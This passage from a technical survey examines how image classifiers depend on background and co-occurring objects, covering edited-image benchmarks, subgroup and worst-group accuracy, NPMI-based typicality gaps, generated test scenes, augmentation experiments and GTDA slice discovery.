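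One of the four models averages its patch embeddings instead of using a CLS token, yet 14.9% of its images were still found but lost, so the problem isn't specific to the CLS token. But a patch's embedding also contains information from other patches, so even if 54 patches are classified as the object, some may not cover any part of it. The found-but-lost cases also don't explain most of the decline with distance. Their frequency changed only modestly, while errors with little sign of the object in the patches became much more common.

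### Backgrounds and distances that break the pattern

The steady decline is an average over backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether a particular background, such as a kitchen, will mislead a classifier. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object's class became more distant, and on 25 of these the trend was strong. The backgrounds with the strongest declines were mostly natural scenes, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often showed a weak or opposite trend. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human settings contain more varied objects and so create weaker expectations, but they have not tested this.

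The result also depends on how one measures distance:

| Source of the distance | Change in average accuracy from near to far |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Linear probe on DINOv2 | Falls by 10.2 points |
| Direct comparison of photos with DINOv2 | Falls, then ends about 2 points higher |
| CLIP embeddings of class names | Falls, then ends above its starting value |
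| Steps in the WordNet tree | Falls, then rises |

The two DINOv2 rows use the same encoder, so the difference comes from how distance is defined. A probe's weights describe the features that separate classes, while the direct comparison describes how similar their photos are overall. If hens and another bird have similar weights, the farmyard features that raise the hen logit will tend to raise the other bird's logit too. A decline with weight distance is therefore partly to be expected from how classifiers work. It does not show that objects become harder to recognise the more they differ in appearance or meaning from what the scene usually contains.

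A narrower worry is that the test is circular, because eight of the 35 tested models were also used to define the distance. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in those eight models, but it also fell by 13.3 points in models from unrelated families, so reusing the same models does not explain the decline.

### Whether the edits themselves cause the errors

Critics can argue that tests with edited images measure a reaction to bad editing. Pasted objects have hard edges and the wrong lighting, and they are often smaller or further from the centre than in ordinary photos. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the cut edges in their images may be unlike anything in the training images.

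ImageNet-9 controls for this by including objects on backgrounds of their own class, which also have cut edges. The researchers measure the effect of the background by comparing accuracy on these images with accuracy on random backgrounds. For the ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes, accuracy was 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photos, but it was already 13.9 points lower on backgrounds of the same class. Only the remaining 6 points clearly come from the background's class. For the network trained on nine classes, 14.3 of the 20.7 points clearly do. Reporting the whole drop as context sensitivity would greatly overstate it, especially for the first network.

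Object size can matter even more. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) shrank the contents of each object's bounding box to fixed sizes and pasted them onto either the photo's own inpainted background or a random one. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy, in percent, on these edited images when the object was in the centre. The same model scored 76.1% on ordinary photos.

| Share of the image | Own background | Random background |
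|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 8.7 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 28.4 |
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 46.6 |

For the largest objects, shrinking and pasting lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and the random background lowered it by another 19. For the smallest, the drops were about 38 and 30 points. The background matters at every size, but its effect can't be separated from that of shrinking when both are changed at once. Moving the object to a corner made little difference to this network, but it lowered the accuracy of another ResNet-50, trained with more varied images, by about 9 points when the object was large and the background random.

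The controls in ImageNet-OOC1k are the most thorough. Editing faults could produce the decline in accuracy with distance only if they became worse as distance increased, because faults equally common at all distances would lower accuracy everywhere. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and found almost no relation to distance. The area of the bounding box made the largest harmful contribution, explaining about 0.4 points of the 14.5-point decline.

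They also estimated the decline after allowing for size, position and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. The decline shrank to 9.9 points but remained clear in every model. About a third of the original decline came from hard cut-outs appearing more often at large distances. On a separate set of 30,000 images, allowing for differences in colour and brightness along the cut edges barely changed the result. The researchers could not rule out that particular objects and scenes clash visually, for example in lighting, and that these clashes become more common with distance.

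When an object is removed, inpainting can put information about it back into the image. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a network that has often seen insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with something like an insect. This could inflate accuracy on empty backgrounds, including the 13.3% in ImageNet-OOC1k, although the researchers' inspection of that dataset should have caught the obvious cases. Covering the object with a plain strip also reveals information, because the size of the covered area is a clue to what the object was. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images in ImageNet-9, compared with 11% for guessing.

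Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting faults don't explain their segmentation results, because removing an object disturbed only certain other classes, whereas faulty patches should have disturbed all of them. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since cars stand on roads and a badly filled hole there would mostly affect the road. Their results on unedited street photos are better evidence. The overlap between the predicted and true sidewalk was 0.67 out of 1 in photos with cars and 0.40 in photos without them. Training the classifier on photos with objects removed also raised its mean average precision from 0.50 to 0.54 on UnRel, a set of unedited photos of objects in unusual relationships. This training should not have helped on unedited photos if the edits had revealed only a sensitivity to bad inpainting.

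*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a test that uses unedited images. The researchers collected real photos that show something associated with a class but not the object itself, and checked whether classifiers gave them lower probabilities for that class than real photos of the object. Every tested model trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes was strongly influenced by the associated features. This confirms that context can lead to a wrong answer in natural photos. Because the photos don't contain the object, the test does not measure how much a change of surroundings affects the classification of an object that is present.

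## Subgroup accuracy for objects in usual and unusual company

In tests with edited images, a classifier may be reacting to the edit rather than to the new context. The alternative is to sort unedited photos into *subgroups*, which are sets of test images that share a property, such as photos of dogs that also contain a frisbee. Differences in accuracy between subgroups show which kinds of image a classifier handles badly, but not why, because both the dogs and the objects around them differ between subgroups.

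### Three measures and what they hide

*Subgroup accuracy* is the share of a subgroup's images that a model classifies correctly. For a subgroup $g$ with $n_g$ images, it is

$$a_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{x\in g} I[f(x)=y]$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $y$ is the label, and $I$ is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The *gap* between two subgroups is the difference between their accuracies. If one contains objects in usual company and the other contains the same classes in unusual company, this is the *typicality gap*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest $a_g$ among the subgroups tested.

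These measures can disagree about which model is better. The table shows two imaginary classifiers tested on 1,000 photos of dogs.

| Subgroup | Photos | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with frisbee | 700 | 92% | 74% |
| Dog with sofa | 250 | 88% | 72% |
| Dog with spoon | 50 | 60% | 68% |
| All photos | 1,000 | 89% | 73% |

Overall accuracy barely reflects performance on spoons. If A got every spoon photo wrong, its average would fall by only 3 points. The accuracy gap between frisbees and spoons is 32 points for A and 6 for B, but the gap doesn't show that B is much less accurate on 95% of the photos. B also has higher worst-group accuracy, at 68% compared with 60% for A, but this measure leaves out the other two subgroups.

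A subgroup's accuracy is also an average, so it can hide differences within the subgroup. If the spoon photos include 25 large dogs and 25 small ones, A might get 90% of the large dogs right and 30% of the small ones. The method can only reveal weaknesses related to properties that someone has chosen and annotated.

### How many images a subgroup needs

Unusual combinations are rare, so the most interesting subgroups are often the smallest. When a model classifies $n_1$ images of one subgroup with accuracy $a_1$ and $n_2$ images of another with accuracy $a_2$, an approximate 95% interval for the true gap is

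$$(a_1-a_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}+\frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 50 images in each subgroup and accuracies of 80% and 70%, the margin is about 17 points. The true gap could be from −7 to 27 points, so these results don't establish that there is a gap. With 500 images in each, the margin is about 5 points and the gap is clearly above zero.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to understate a model's true accuracy on its worst subgroup, because the lowest result is partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 subgroups, and a researcher tests 50 images from each. The lowest of the 20 results will average about 69%, and there is a 71% chance that at least one subgroup scores 70% or less. With 500 images per subgroup, the lowest result still averages about 77%.

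Worst-group accuracies from studies with different numbers of subgroups therefore aren't directly comparable. One remedy is to use half of the images to find the worst subgroup and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example, the second measurement would average 80%.

### Sorting photos by setting

For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) searched the web for phrases such as "ship on grass" and paid workers to annotate the results. They kept about 21,000 photos of ten kinds of object, sorted by time of day, weather and location, and then marked each pairing of object and setting as common or uncommon.

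A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 20 points less accurate on objects in uncommon locations than in common ones, 23 points less accurate in uncommon weather and 9 points less accurate at night. For CLIP, the gaps were 15, 17 and 0 points. The location gap is the best evidence about the effect of context, because darkness, rain and fog also change how the object itself looks.

Even the location gap may include some correct answers, because the scoring counts any class outside the ten as an error. For example, "seashore" is marked wrong for a plane on the water. The subgroups also shrink quickly when uncommon properties combine. There are 14,144 photos with no uncommon property, 5,974 with one, 674 with two and 21 with three. Only five photos show ships indoors, so each one changes that subgroup's accuracy by 20 points.

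### Two definitions of unusual context

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) uses existing annotations of COCO photos, including labels for regions such as grass, sky and road. It fine-tunes ResNet-50 networks to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photo contains a cow. A difficult image can then be a *hard positive*, which contains the object in an unusual context, or a *hard negative*, which shows the usual context without the object, such as a street with no cars. Ordinary subgroup accuracy for cows would miss the hard negatives, because those photos contain no cow.

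Context is defined in two ways. The first definition covers things that tend to accompany the object and take up more of the picture than it does, such as grass for cows. The second compares a photo's captions with the average caption for photos of that object. The two definitions can disagree. A photo of cows standing on pavement is a hard positive under the first definition because there is no grass, but not under the second, because the captions are still about cows. Another photo, of cows grazing on a large field behind a giraffe, is a hard positive only under the second definition, because it has the usual grass but its captions are mostly about the giraffe.

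The definition also affects how well a remedy appears to work. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) is a training method that concentrates on whichever predefined group currently has the highest loss. The table compares its results on difficult images with those of ordinary training. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher value to a random image with the object than to a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, the score measures how well the model separates land birds from water birds on mismatched backgrounds.

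| Difficult images | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 |
| COCO, by accompanying things | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| COCO, by captions | 0.826 | 0.849 |

For COCO, the training groups were defined by whether the object and its strongest accompanying thing were each present, so they matched the first definition better than the second. Madras and Zemel conclude that simple composite datasets may exaggerate how well such methods work. Methods that did better on the difficult images tended to do worse on the easy ones.

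### Separate scores for background and companion

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to measure the effects of background and context object separately. Each image shows a car in the middle and another object on its right, both pasted onto a background. The classifier must label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The background is either urban or rural, and so is the other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The combinations of car type, background and object make eight subgroups.

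In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 training images. The test images contain all combinations equally often. Li and colleagues weight the subgroup accuracies by the training frequencies to get a baseline. They report how far accuracy falls below it when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

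In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reports a baseline accuracy of 98.5% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower with an unusual background, 10.1 points lower with an unusual object, and 61.4 points lower with both. One misleading cue was usually not enough to change the answer, because the other cue still supported the correct one. The baseline hardly reflects the failure on images with both an unusual background and an unusual object, since classifying all of them correctly would raise it by less than 0.2 points.

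Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. This is evidence of the failure, but it can't show whether the background or the object matters more, because both are unusual in that subgroup. The figure is also imprecise. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 500 test images, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, gives 1,000. Eight equal subgroups would have about 62 or 125 images each, so the margin around 20% would be about 10 or 7 points.

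Fixing one weakness can make another worse. Alavi analyses a simplified classifier that adds up evidence from the target and each cue, and is correct when the total is positive. Suppose the car contributes 2, and the background and the context object each contribute 3 if they match the car and −3 if they don't. Training on images with random backgrounds makes the classifier ignore the background.

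| What is unusual | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Object | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The classifier now fails when only the object is unusual, because it can no longer rely on a matching background. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this change, since the classifier already misclassified the subgroup with both cues unusual and still does. Alavi proves that, in this simplified setting, worst-group accuracy never falls as training neutralises more cues, even though accuracy on individual subgroups can.

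### Measuring how usual a companion is

UrbanCars has one companion per car and only two types of companion. For everyday scenes, Gairola and colleagues rank companions with *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). For two classes $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain class $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both $i$ and $j$. If the classes appeared independently, $p(i,j)$ would equal $p(i)\,p(j)$ and the score would be 0.

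Suppose one class appears in 5% of images, another in 4%, and both together in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.2% of images, so the actual rate is five times the expected one. The score is ln 5 / −ln 0.01 = 1.61 / 4.61 = 0.35. If they appeared together in only 0.1% of images, half the expected rate, the score would be −0.10.

The denominator makes scores comparable between common and rare classes. Two classes that always appear together co-occur 10 times as often as expected by chance if each is in 10% of images, and 100 times as often if each is in 1%, but both pairs have an NPMI of 1. The score approaches −1 as the share of images containing both classes approaches zero.

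Gairola and colleagues computed the NPMI score for all pairs of COCO's 80 classes from 117,266 training photos. A toaster is usual company for a microwave, unusual company for a car, and never appears with a giraffe. The score agrees well with people's expectations. Five raters judged how often 200 pairs of named objects occur in the same scene, and their combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the score. The score measures only how often objects appear together, not whether they have any practical connection.

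### The typicality gap in COCO photos

To build the test sets, Gairola and colleagues took each class in turn as the target and ranked its companions by NPMI, labeling the top fifth typical and the bottom fifth atypical. A validation photo of the target goes into the typical set if it contains at least one typical companion and no atypical one, and into the atypical set if the reverse is true. Typical photos were about nine times as common, so the researchers discarded most of them to balance the sets for each target, leaving 465 typical and 389 atypical photos.

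All the models in the table scored lower on the atypical photos.

| Model | Kind | Score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | Detector | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector guided by text | Average precision | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | Self-supervised encoder | F1 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Detector | Average precision | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Image–text model | Mean average precision | 9.5 |
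| OpenCLIP | Image–text model | Mean average precision | 11.0 |

The choice of score can change the gap more than the choice of model does, so the table does not rank model families by context sensitivity. For two similar versions of a fine-tuned DINOv3, the gap was 3.9 points in F1 and 9.2 points in mean average precision. The models also differ in size and training data, so their gaps don't show which of these matters.

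The small number of photos is a more serious limit. A fine-tuned DINOv3 with standard training had an F1 of 79.8% on typical photos and 74.3% on atypical ones. If these were simple accuracies on 465 and 389 photos, the margin of error on the 5.5-point gap would be almost 6 points. The true margin may differ because F1 counts labels and each photo has several, but the calculation shows that small differences between models on these sets mean little. Of the 80 classes, 16 have no atypical photos and another 28 have only one or two.

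Agreement among the models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all classified the same photos. If the 389 atypical photos happen to show smaller or blurrier objects, every model will score lower on them.

The results for different cut-offs also suggest noise. For a Co-DINO ResNet-50 with standard training, the gap was 9.2 points between the top and bottom fifths of companions but only 4.9 points between the top and bottom tenths, where the sharper contrast would be expected to widen it. Splitting the companions into halves, the mildest contrast, also gave 9.2 points. The gap was above zero for every cut-off and training method that the researchers tried, so its direction is more certain than its size.

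Larger natural test sets also support the direction of the gap. The researchers compared 4,349 typical and 3,834 atypical photos from Objects365, another collection of everyday photos, using that collection's own co-occurrence statistics. The gap was 7.9 points for the fine-tuned DINOv3, well above the margin of about 2 points from the same rough calculation, and 4.6 points for the Co-DINO ResNet-50.

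### Adding companions in generated scenes

In COCO's validation photos, 49% of class pairs never appear together, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 scenes, which they call STRANGE-Bench. Each scene has a target object and up to five companions, chosen to be usual or unusual for the target and for each other. A language model writes a caption that gives each object a position, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generates an image from the caption. Other models check the image for missing or unwanted objects.

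This design controls for several factors that vary freely in natural photos. The typical and atypical sets have the same number of scenes for each number of companions, and the objects have nearly the same average size and position in both sets. But the two sets still contain different combinations of companion classes.

The table shows the F1 of the fine-tuned DINOv3, followed by the gaps in average precision for two detectors.

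| Companions | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, atypical | DINOv3 gap | Co-DINO gap | Grounding DINO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

When an object has no companions, only the background differs, and an unusual background did not lower this DINOv3 model's score. Each added unusual companion lowered the score further, while usual companions made little difference, so crowding alone can't explain the decline. For the detectors, the gaps between usual and unusual company levelled off after two companions. Detectors analyse separate regions of the image, which may limit the effect of unusual companions, but they also differ from DINOv3 in training and scoring.

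Between 43% and 58% of the target-companion pairings in the atypical scenes never occur in COCO's training photos, so these scenes are much stranger than the atypical photos. The gap of 40.6 points is therefore not an estimate for ordinary photos.

Co-DINO's gap was no larger for small targets. With one companion and a target box covering at most 4% of the image, it was 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 in the ordinary one-companion scenes. This seems to conflict with the finding that people depend most on context for small objects, but 4% of these images is a square about 200 pixels wide, large enough to show an object clearly.

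### Whether people find the same scenes difficult

An image generator was probably trained on few pictures of giraffes beside toasters, so it might draw them badly. To check this, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list every object they could identify in 200 scenes. Half the scenes showed a target object alone in a natural setting, and half showed a target with objects that never appear with it in COCO, with some exceptions for very common classes.

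People named the target in 98.3% of the typical images and 97.3% of the atypical ones. The fine-tuned DINOv3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. With 100 scenes in each set, this 31-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance doesn't explain it. In a separate check of 330 scenes, raters approved the typical and atypical images at similar rates, differing by 2.2 points on average.

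These checks used an earlier version of the benchmark with looser filtering, and they can't rule out faults that people overlook but that disturb a network. Such faults are a less likely explanation, though, because another DINOv3 with the same architecture, trained on photos with extra objects pasted in, recognised the target in 96.0% of the strange scenes.

### Co-occurrence statistics from a second dataset

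COCO provides the natural test photos, the NPMI scores that define unusual company, and the training photos for several of these models. The researchers tested whether the gap depends on this overlap by re-sorting the COCO photos using co-occurrence statistics from 1.7 million Objects365 photos.

| Model with standard training or none on COCO | Gap with COCO statistics | Gap with Objects365 statistics |
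|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points for every model compared this way, but didn't disappear. Some of this reduction is expected if the models are sensitive to context. A model trained on COCO learns which objects appear together there, so COCO's statistics should predict its errors better than statistics from another collection.

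The generated scenes also passed this test, so the division into usual and unusual company is not specific to COCO. A typical pairing had a higher Objects365 score than an atypical one at least 97% of the time. In the set built from objects that never appear with the target in COCO, 36% of the pairings never occur in Objects365 either.

### What the score counts

The F1 scores cover every labelled object in a scene, not just the target. In an atypical scene with four companions, the target is one of five objects, and each of the others is in unusual company too. If a model finds the target and one companion and adds no false labels, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57. The score of 48.0 therefore doesn't mean that DINOv3 recognised 48% of targets.

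The comparison with people measures the effect more directly because it counted only the target. DINOv3's recognition of the target fell by 31 points. Its F1 over all objects fell by a similar 28.7 points, from 91.3% for targets alone in natural settings to 62.6% for the set with companions that never appear together in COCO. So counting every object doesn't greatly exaggerate the effect for one or two companions. With four companions, it is unclear how much of the 40.6-point gap reflects poorer recognition of the target.

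DINOv3's fixed 50% threshold also affects its F1 score. Suppose unusual company lowers the dog logit from 0.5 to −0.5. The sigmoid output falls from 62% to 38%, so the model no longer reports a dog, even if "dog" still scores higher than every class absent from the scene. This miss would lower F1, but mean average precision might not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Lowering the threshold for every class might recover some of these labels while adding more false ones. The threshold can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap also grew with the number of companion objects for CLIP and OpenCLIP, which the researchers scored without a threshold. For LLaVA-OneVision, which listed objects in words, the gaps were smaller and did not grow.

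### Changing the companions during training

Changing which objects appear together in the training photos is a more direct test of whether unusual company causes the errors than comparing subgroups, which can't prove it. If a model relies on the context objects that appeared with an object in training, training it on more varied combinations should narrow the accuracy gap.

Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 on COCO in several ways. *Copy-Paste* adds objects cut out of other training photos. *XPaste* adds both real and generated objects, chosen with equal probability from all classes, so many end up in unusual company. *Mosaic* joins four photos into one. The researchers' own method, *Anchor-Atypicality Sampling*, chooses unusual companions more often. It gives class $j$ a probability proportional to

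$$e^{3.5\,(1-\text{NPMI}(a,j))/2}$$

where $a$ is the class of the largest object in the photo. A companion with an NPMI of −0.35 is then 3.4 times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.35.

The table gives F1 scores for the natural COCO photos. The last two columns show the average gap across generated scenes with zero to four companions and the score on the set whose companions never appear together in COCO.

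| Training | Typical photos | Atypical photos | Gap, photos | Gap, generated | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Mosaic | 71.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 70.6 |
| Copy-Paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| XPaste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| XPaste, favouring unusual companions | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

On the photos, Mosaic narrowed the gap only by lowering both scores. On the generated scenes, pasting removed almost the whole gap and also raised the score on typical scenes. Some of XPaste's gain could come from training on generated objects, but Copy-Paste used only real objects and still reduced the gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points.

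Plain XPaste produced nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that varied companions matter more than deliberately unusual ones. For the last row, the researchers also added 7,805 generated scenes to the training set and averaged the weights of two versions of the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unusual companions. The linear probe gives a cleaner comparison because they changed only which objects they pasted. Favouring unusual companions reduced the probe's gap on generated scenes from 8.1 to 6.0 points. No kind of pasting brought that gap below 6 points, so some of the dependence on companions may come from the frozen encoder's features.

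Deleting companion objects from the training photos had little effect on the gap. In photos that contained exactly two classes, the researchers painted out one and kept only the other's label. The gap on generated scenes fell from 20.0 to 18.2 points, while the gap on COCO photos rose from 4.8 to 5.2. They conclude that training with varied companions makes a model less sensitive to context, and that training on an object alone doesn't prepare the model for unusual companions.

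That explanation fits the results, but the two treatments were unequal. Deletion affected only the 31% of training photos with exactly two classes and removed one class from each, while XPaste could add many objects to any photo. Pasting also changes the number, size and position of objects. Shetty and colleagues had more success with deletion when training an older network. A stricter test would paste the same number of objects into two versions of the training set, with usual companions in one and unusual companions in the other.

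The benefit was also much smaller on natural photos. On COCO, XPaste narrowed the gap from 5.5 to 4.1 points, but the test sets are too small to measure that difference reliably. On the larger Objects365 sets, sorted by that collection's own statistics, the gap was 7.9 points with standard training, 7.8 with XPaste and 7.5 with Copy-Paste. The experiments are therefore good evidence that which objects appear together in training causes most of the gap in the generated scenes, but they don't show how much of the gap in natural photos comes from this rather than from other differences between the photos.

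## Finding subgroups from the models' own predictions

To sort photos of an object by what else appears in them, a researcher needs a record of everything in each photo, which ImageNet and most other collections lack. A researcher who doesn't yet suspect that frisbees mislead a classifier has no reason to pay people to label frisbees, so the weakness stays hidden in the classifier's average accuracy on dogs.

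Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem *hidden stratification*. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of their examples, in which models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. The models often made errors on X-rays without a drain. A missed collapse is especially dangerous in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. Hospital records don't always mention the drain, so someone may have to look at each X-ray to sort them.

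*Slice discovery* methods search for such subgroups, or "slices", automatically. They use image embeddings and the classifier's predictions instead of annotations.

### How GTDA builds a map of predictions

The method of Liu and colleagues, graph-based topological data analysis or GTDA, draws a map in which images with similar content and similar predictions are close together. It starts from an embedding of every image and a table of class probabilities, with one row per image and one column per class. These are the steps, with the settings used for ImageNet:

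1. Link each image to the five images with the most similar embeddings.
2. Smooth the probabilities along the links, so that each image's scores move towards those of its neighbours.
3. Rescale each column to run from 0 to 1.
4. Find the class whose score varies most within a group of linked images, and cut the range of that score in half. The lower half extends slightly past the midpoint, so a few images belong to both halves.
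5. Within each half, separate any images that no path of links connects.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on every group that still has more than 25 images, unless its scores are almost identical.
7. Merge groups of five or fewer images into a neighbouring group. Draw each group as a point and join two points if their groups share an image. Small isolated clusters of points get an extra link to their nearest neighbours.

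The smoothing in step 2 has the formula

$$s_i^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,s_i^{(0)} + \alpha \times \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} s_j^{(t)}$$

where $s_i^{(0)}$ is image $i$'s original score for a class, $N(i)$ is the set of images linked to it, and $t$ counts the rounds. With $\alpha=0.5$, an image keeps half of its original score and takes the other half from the average of its neighbours. Ten rounds of this reduce the influence of single odd predictions.

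The method is workable for many classes because it cuts one score at a time. An older method called Mapper divides all the scores into bins at once. With 1,000 classes, even two bins per class would give 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, nearly all of them empty. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Mapper left about 28% of the images in tiny fragments or discarded them as noise.

### A toy case with ten photos

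Suppose ten photos, numbered 1 to 10, all have the label "hook", and a link joins each photo to the next. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the score for "hook", one round of smoothing and a limit of five images per group. It also skips the merging of very small groups.

| Photo | What it shows | Hook score | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of a hook | 30 | 30.0 |
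| 2 | Part of a hook | 30 | 32.5 |
| 3 | Part of a hook | 40 | 47.5 |
| 4 | Whole hook | 80 | 72.5 |
| 5 | Whole hook | 90 | 77.5 |
| 6 | Whole hook | 50 | 70.0 |
| 7 | Whole hook | 90 | 62.5 |
| 8 | Hook and chain | 20 | 35.0 |
| 9 | Hook and chain | 10 | 12.5 |
| 10 | Hook and chain | 10 | 10.0 |

Photo 6 has a low score for a whole hook, but both of its neighbours score 90, so smoothing raises it to 70.

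The smoothed scores run from 10 to 77.5, with a midpoint of 43.75. If the lower half extends past the midpoint by a fifth of its width, it ends at 50.5. Photos 1–3 and 8–10 then fall in the lower half and photos 3–7 in the upper half, so photo 3 is in both. Within the lower half, no path of links connects photos 1–3 to photos 8–10, so they become separate groups.

The result is three groups: partly visible hooks, mostly whole hooks, and hooks with chains. The map joins the first two because they share photo 3. The third group shares no photo with the others, so the last step connects it through the link between photos 7 and 8.

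If the classifier labels a photo "hook" only when the score is at least 50, it gets four of the ten photos right. Sorting by score alone would leave the six errors in one group, but the links divide them into two. GTDA doesn't name the two groups, so a person has to look at photos 8 to 10 and notice the chains, and might notice something else they have in common.

### Comparing two models on one map

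To compare two ImageNet classifiers, Liu and colleagues put the models' probability tables side by side, which gives 2,000 columns. A group can then split wherever either model's scores vary. Suppose a second model recognises the partly visible hooks in the toy case but still fails on the hooks with chains. Its accuracy is 70%, compared with 40% for the first model. The map also shows that the improvement comes entirely from the partly visible hooks.

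Liu and colleagues made two such comparisons, AlexNet with ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 with VOLO. AlexNet is the University of Toronto network that won the 2012 competition, and VOLO was among the most accurate networks at the time of the study. The top-1 accuracies of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VOLO are about 60%, 75% and 87%. Each comparison covered 1,331,167 training and validation images and produced more than 60,000 groups. The first comparison took a little over seven hours to compute.

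For "screwdriver", AlexNet was accurate mainly when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible. It often failed when only one part was visible, when a person was using the screwdriver, or when the background was slightly complex. ResNet-50 remained accurate on these groups.

In the "hook" class, ResNet-50 and VOLO were both accurate on photos of a single hook. When a chain was also present, ResNet-50 often predicted "chain". It also did badly on partly visible hooks, hooks of unusual shape and photos with many hooks. VOLO was much more accurate on the class as a whole.

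The chain is the clearest example of a competing object in these comparisons, but "chain" is also a correct answer for a photo that contains one. Liu and colleagues describe the other difficult groups of hooks by the hooks' visibility, shape and number, not by a competing object. Better handling of context therefore can't be the main explanation for VOLO's higher accuracy on hooks. It can't be the main explanation for ResNet-50's higher accuracy on screwdrivers either, because much of that difference involves partly visible tools.

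### Is VOLO less easily distracted, or does it favour a label?

"Desktop computer" is the class on which Liu and colleagues base their strongest conclusion. ResNet-50 and VOLO had nearly the same accuracy on it, in both training and validation photos, but made their mistakes in different places. The map showed several groups of confusing photos:

- old-fashioned desktop computers labelled "space bar" or "screen";
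- CD players and hard discs that look like a computer's case;
- scenes with a desk, a monitor and a desktop computer together;
- photos labelled "mouse" that also show a monitor or keyboard.

VOLO tended to predict "desktop computer" for all of these, even when the recorded label was different. Liu and colleagues conclude that its predictions for this class are more robust to other objects in the photo and to similar objects from other classes.

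That interpretation is reasonable for the scenes with a desk, a monitor and a computer, because "desktop computer" correctly describes the photo and the prediction stays the same when other objects are present. But a model that favours that label whenever it sees office equipment would behave the same way. If a photo shows only a hard disc, predicting "desktop computer" is a fine-grained confusion, one of the weaknesses to which VOLO is supposedly less prone.

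A bias toward "desktop computer" is plausible, because it was one of the clearest cases in which Beyer and colleagues found that models predict ImageNet's usual label when several are valid. A model with this bias would also predict "desktop computer" for the exceptions, which ImageNet labels "mouse" or "screen".

Photos without the computer would help to distinguish the two explanations. Imagine 100 photos of desks with a desktop computer and 100 similar photos without one, tested on two models:

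| Photos | Model A answers "desktop computer" | Model B answers "desktop computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Desk with a desktop computer | 90 | 90 |
| Desk without one | 5 | 60 |

The second row shows that model B gives the answer for most desks, whether or not there is a computer on them. On the first row alone, both models look equally robust.

Editing the photos would give a more direct test. A researcher could paint out the computer and leave the monitor, desk and mouse. If VOLO still predicts "desktop computer", the surroundings are enough to produce the label. The researcher could also keep the computer and remove the other objects. If VOLO is less affected by those objects than ResNet-50, its score for "desktop computer" should change less than ResNet-50's.

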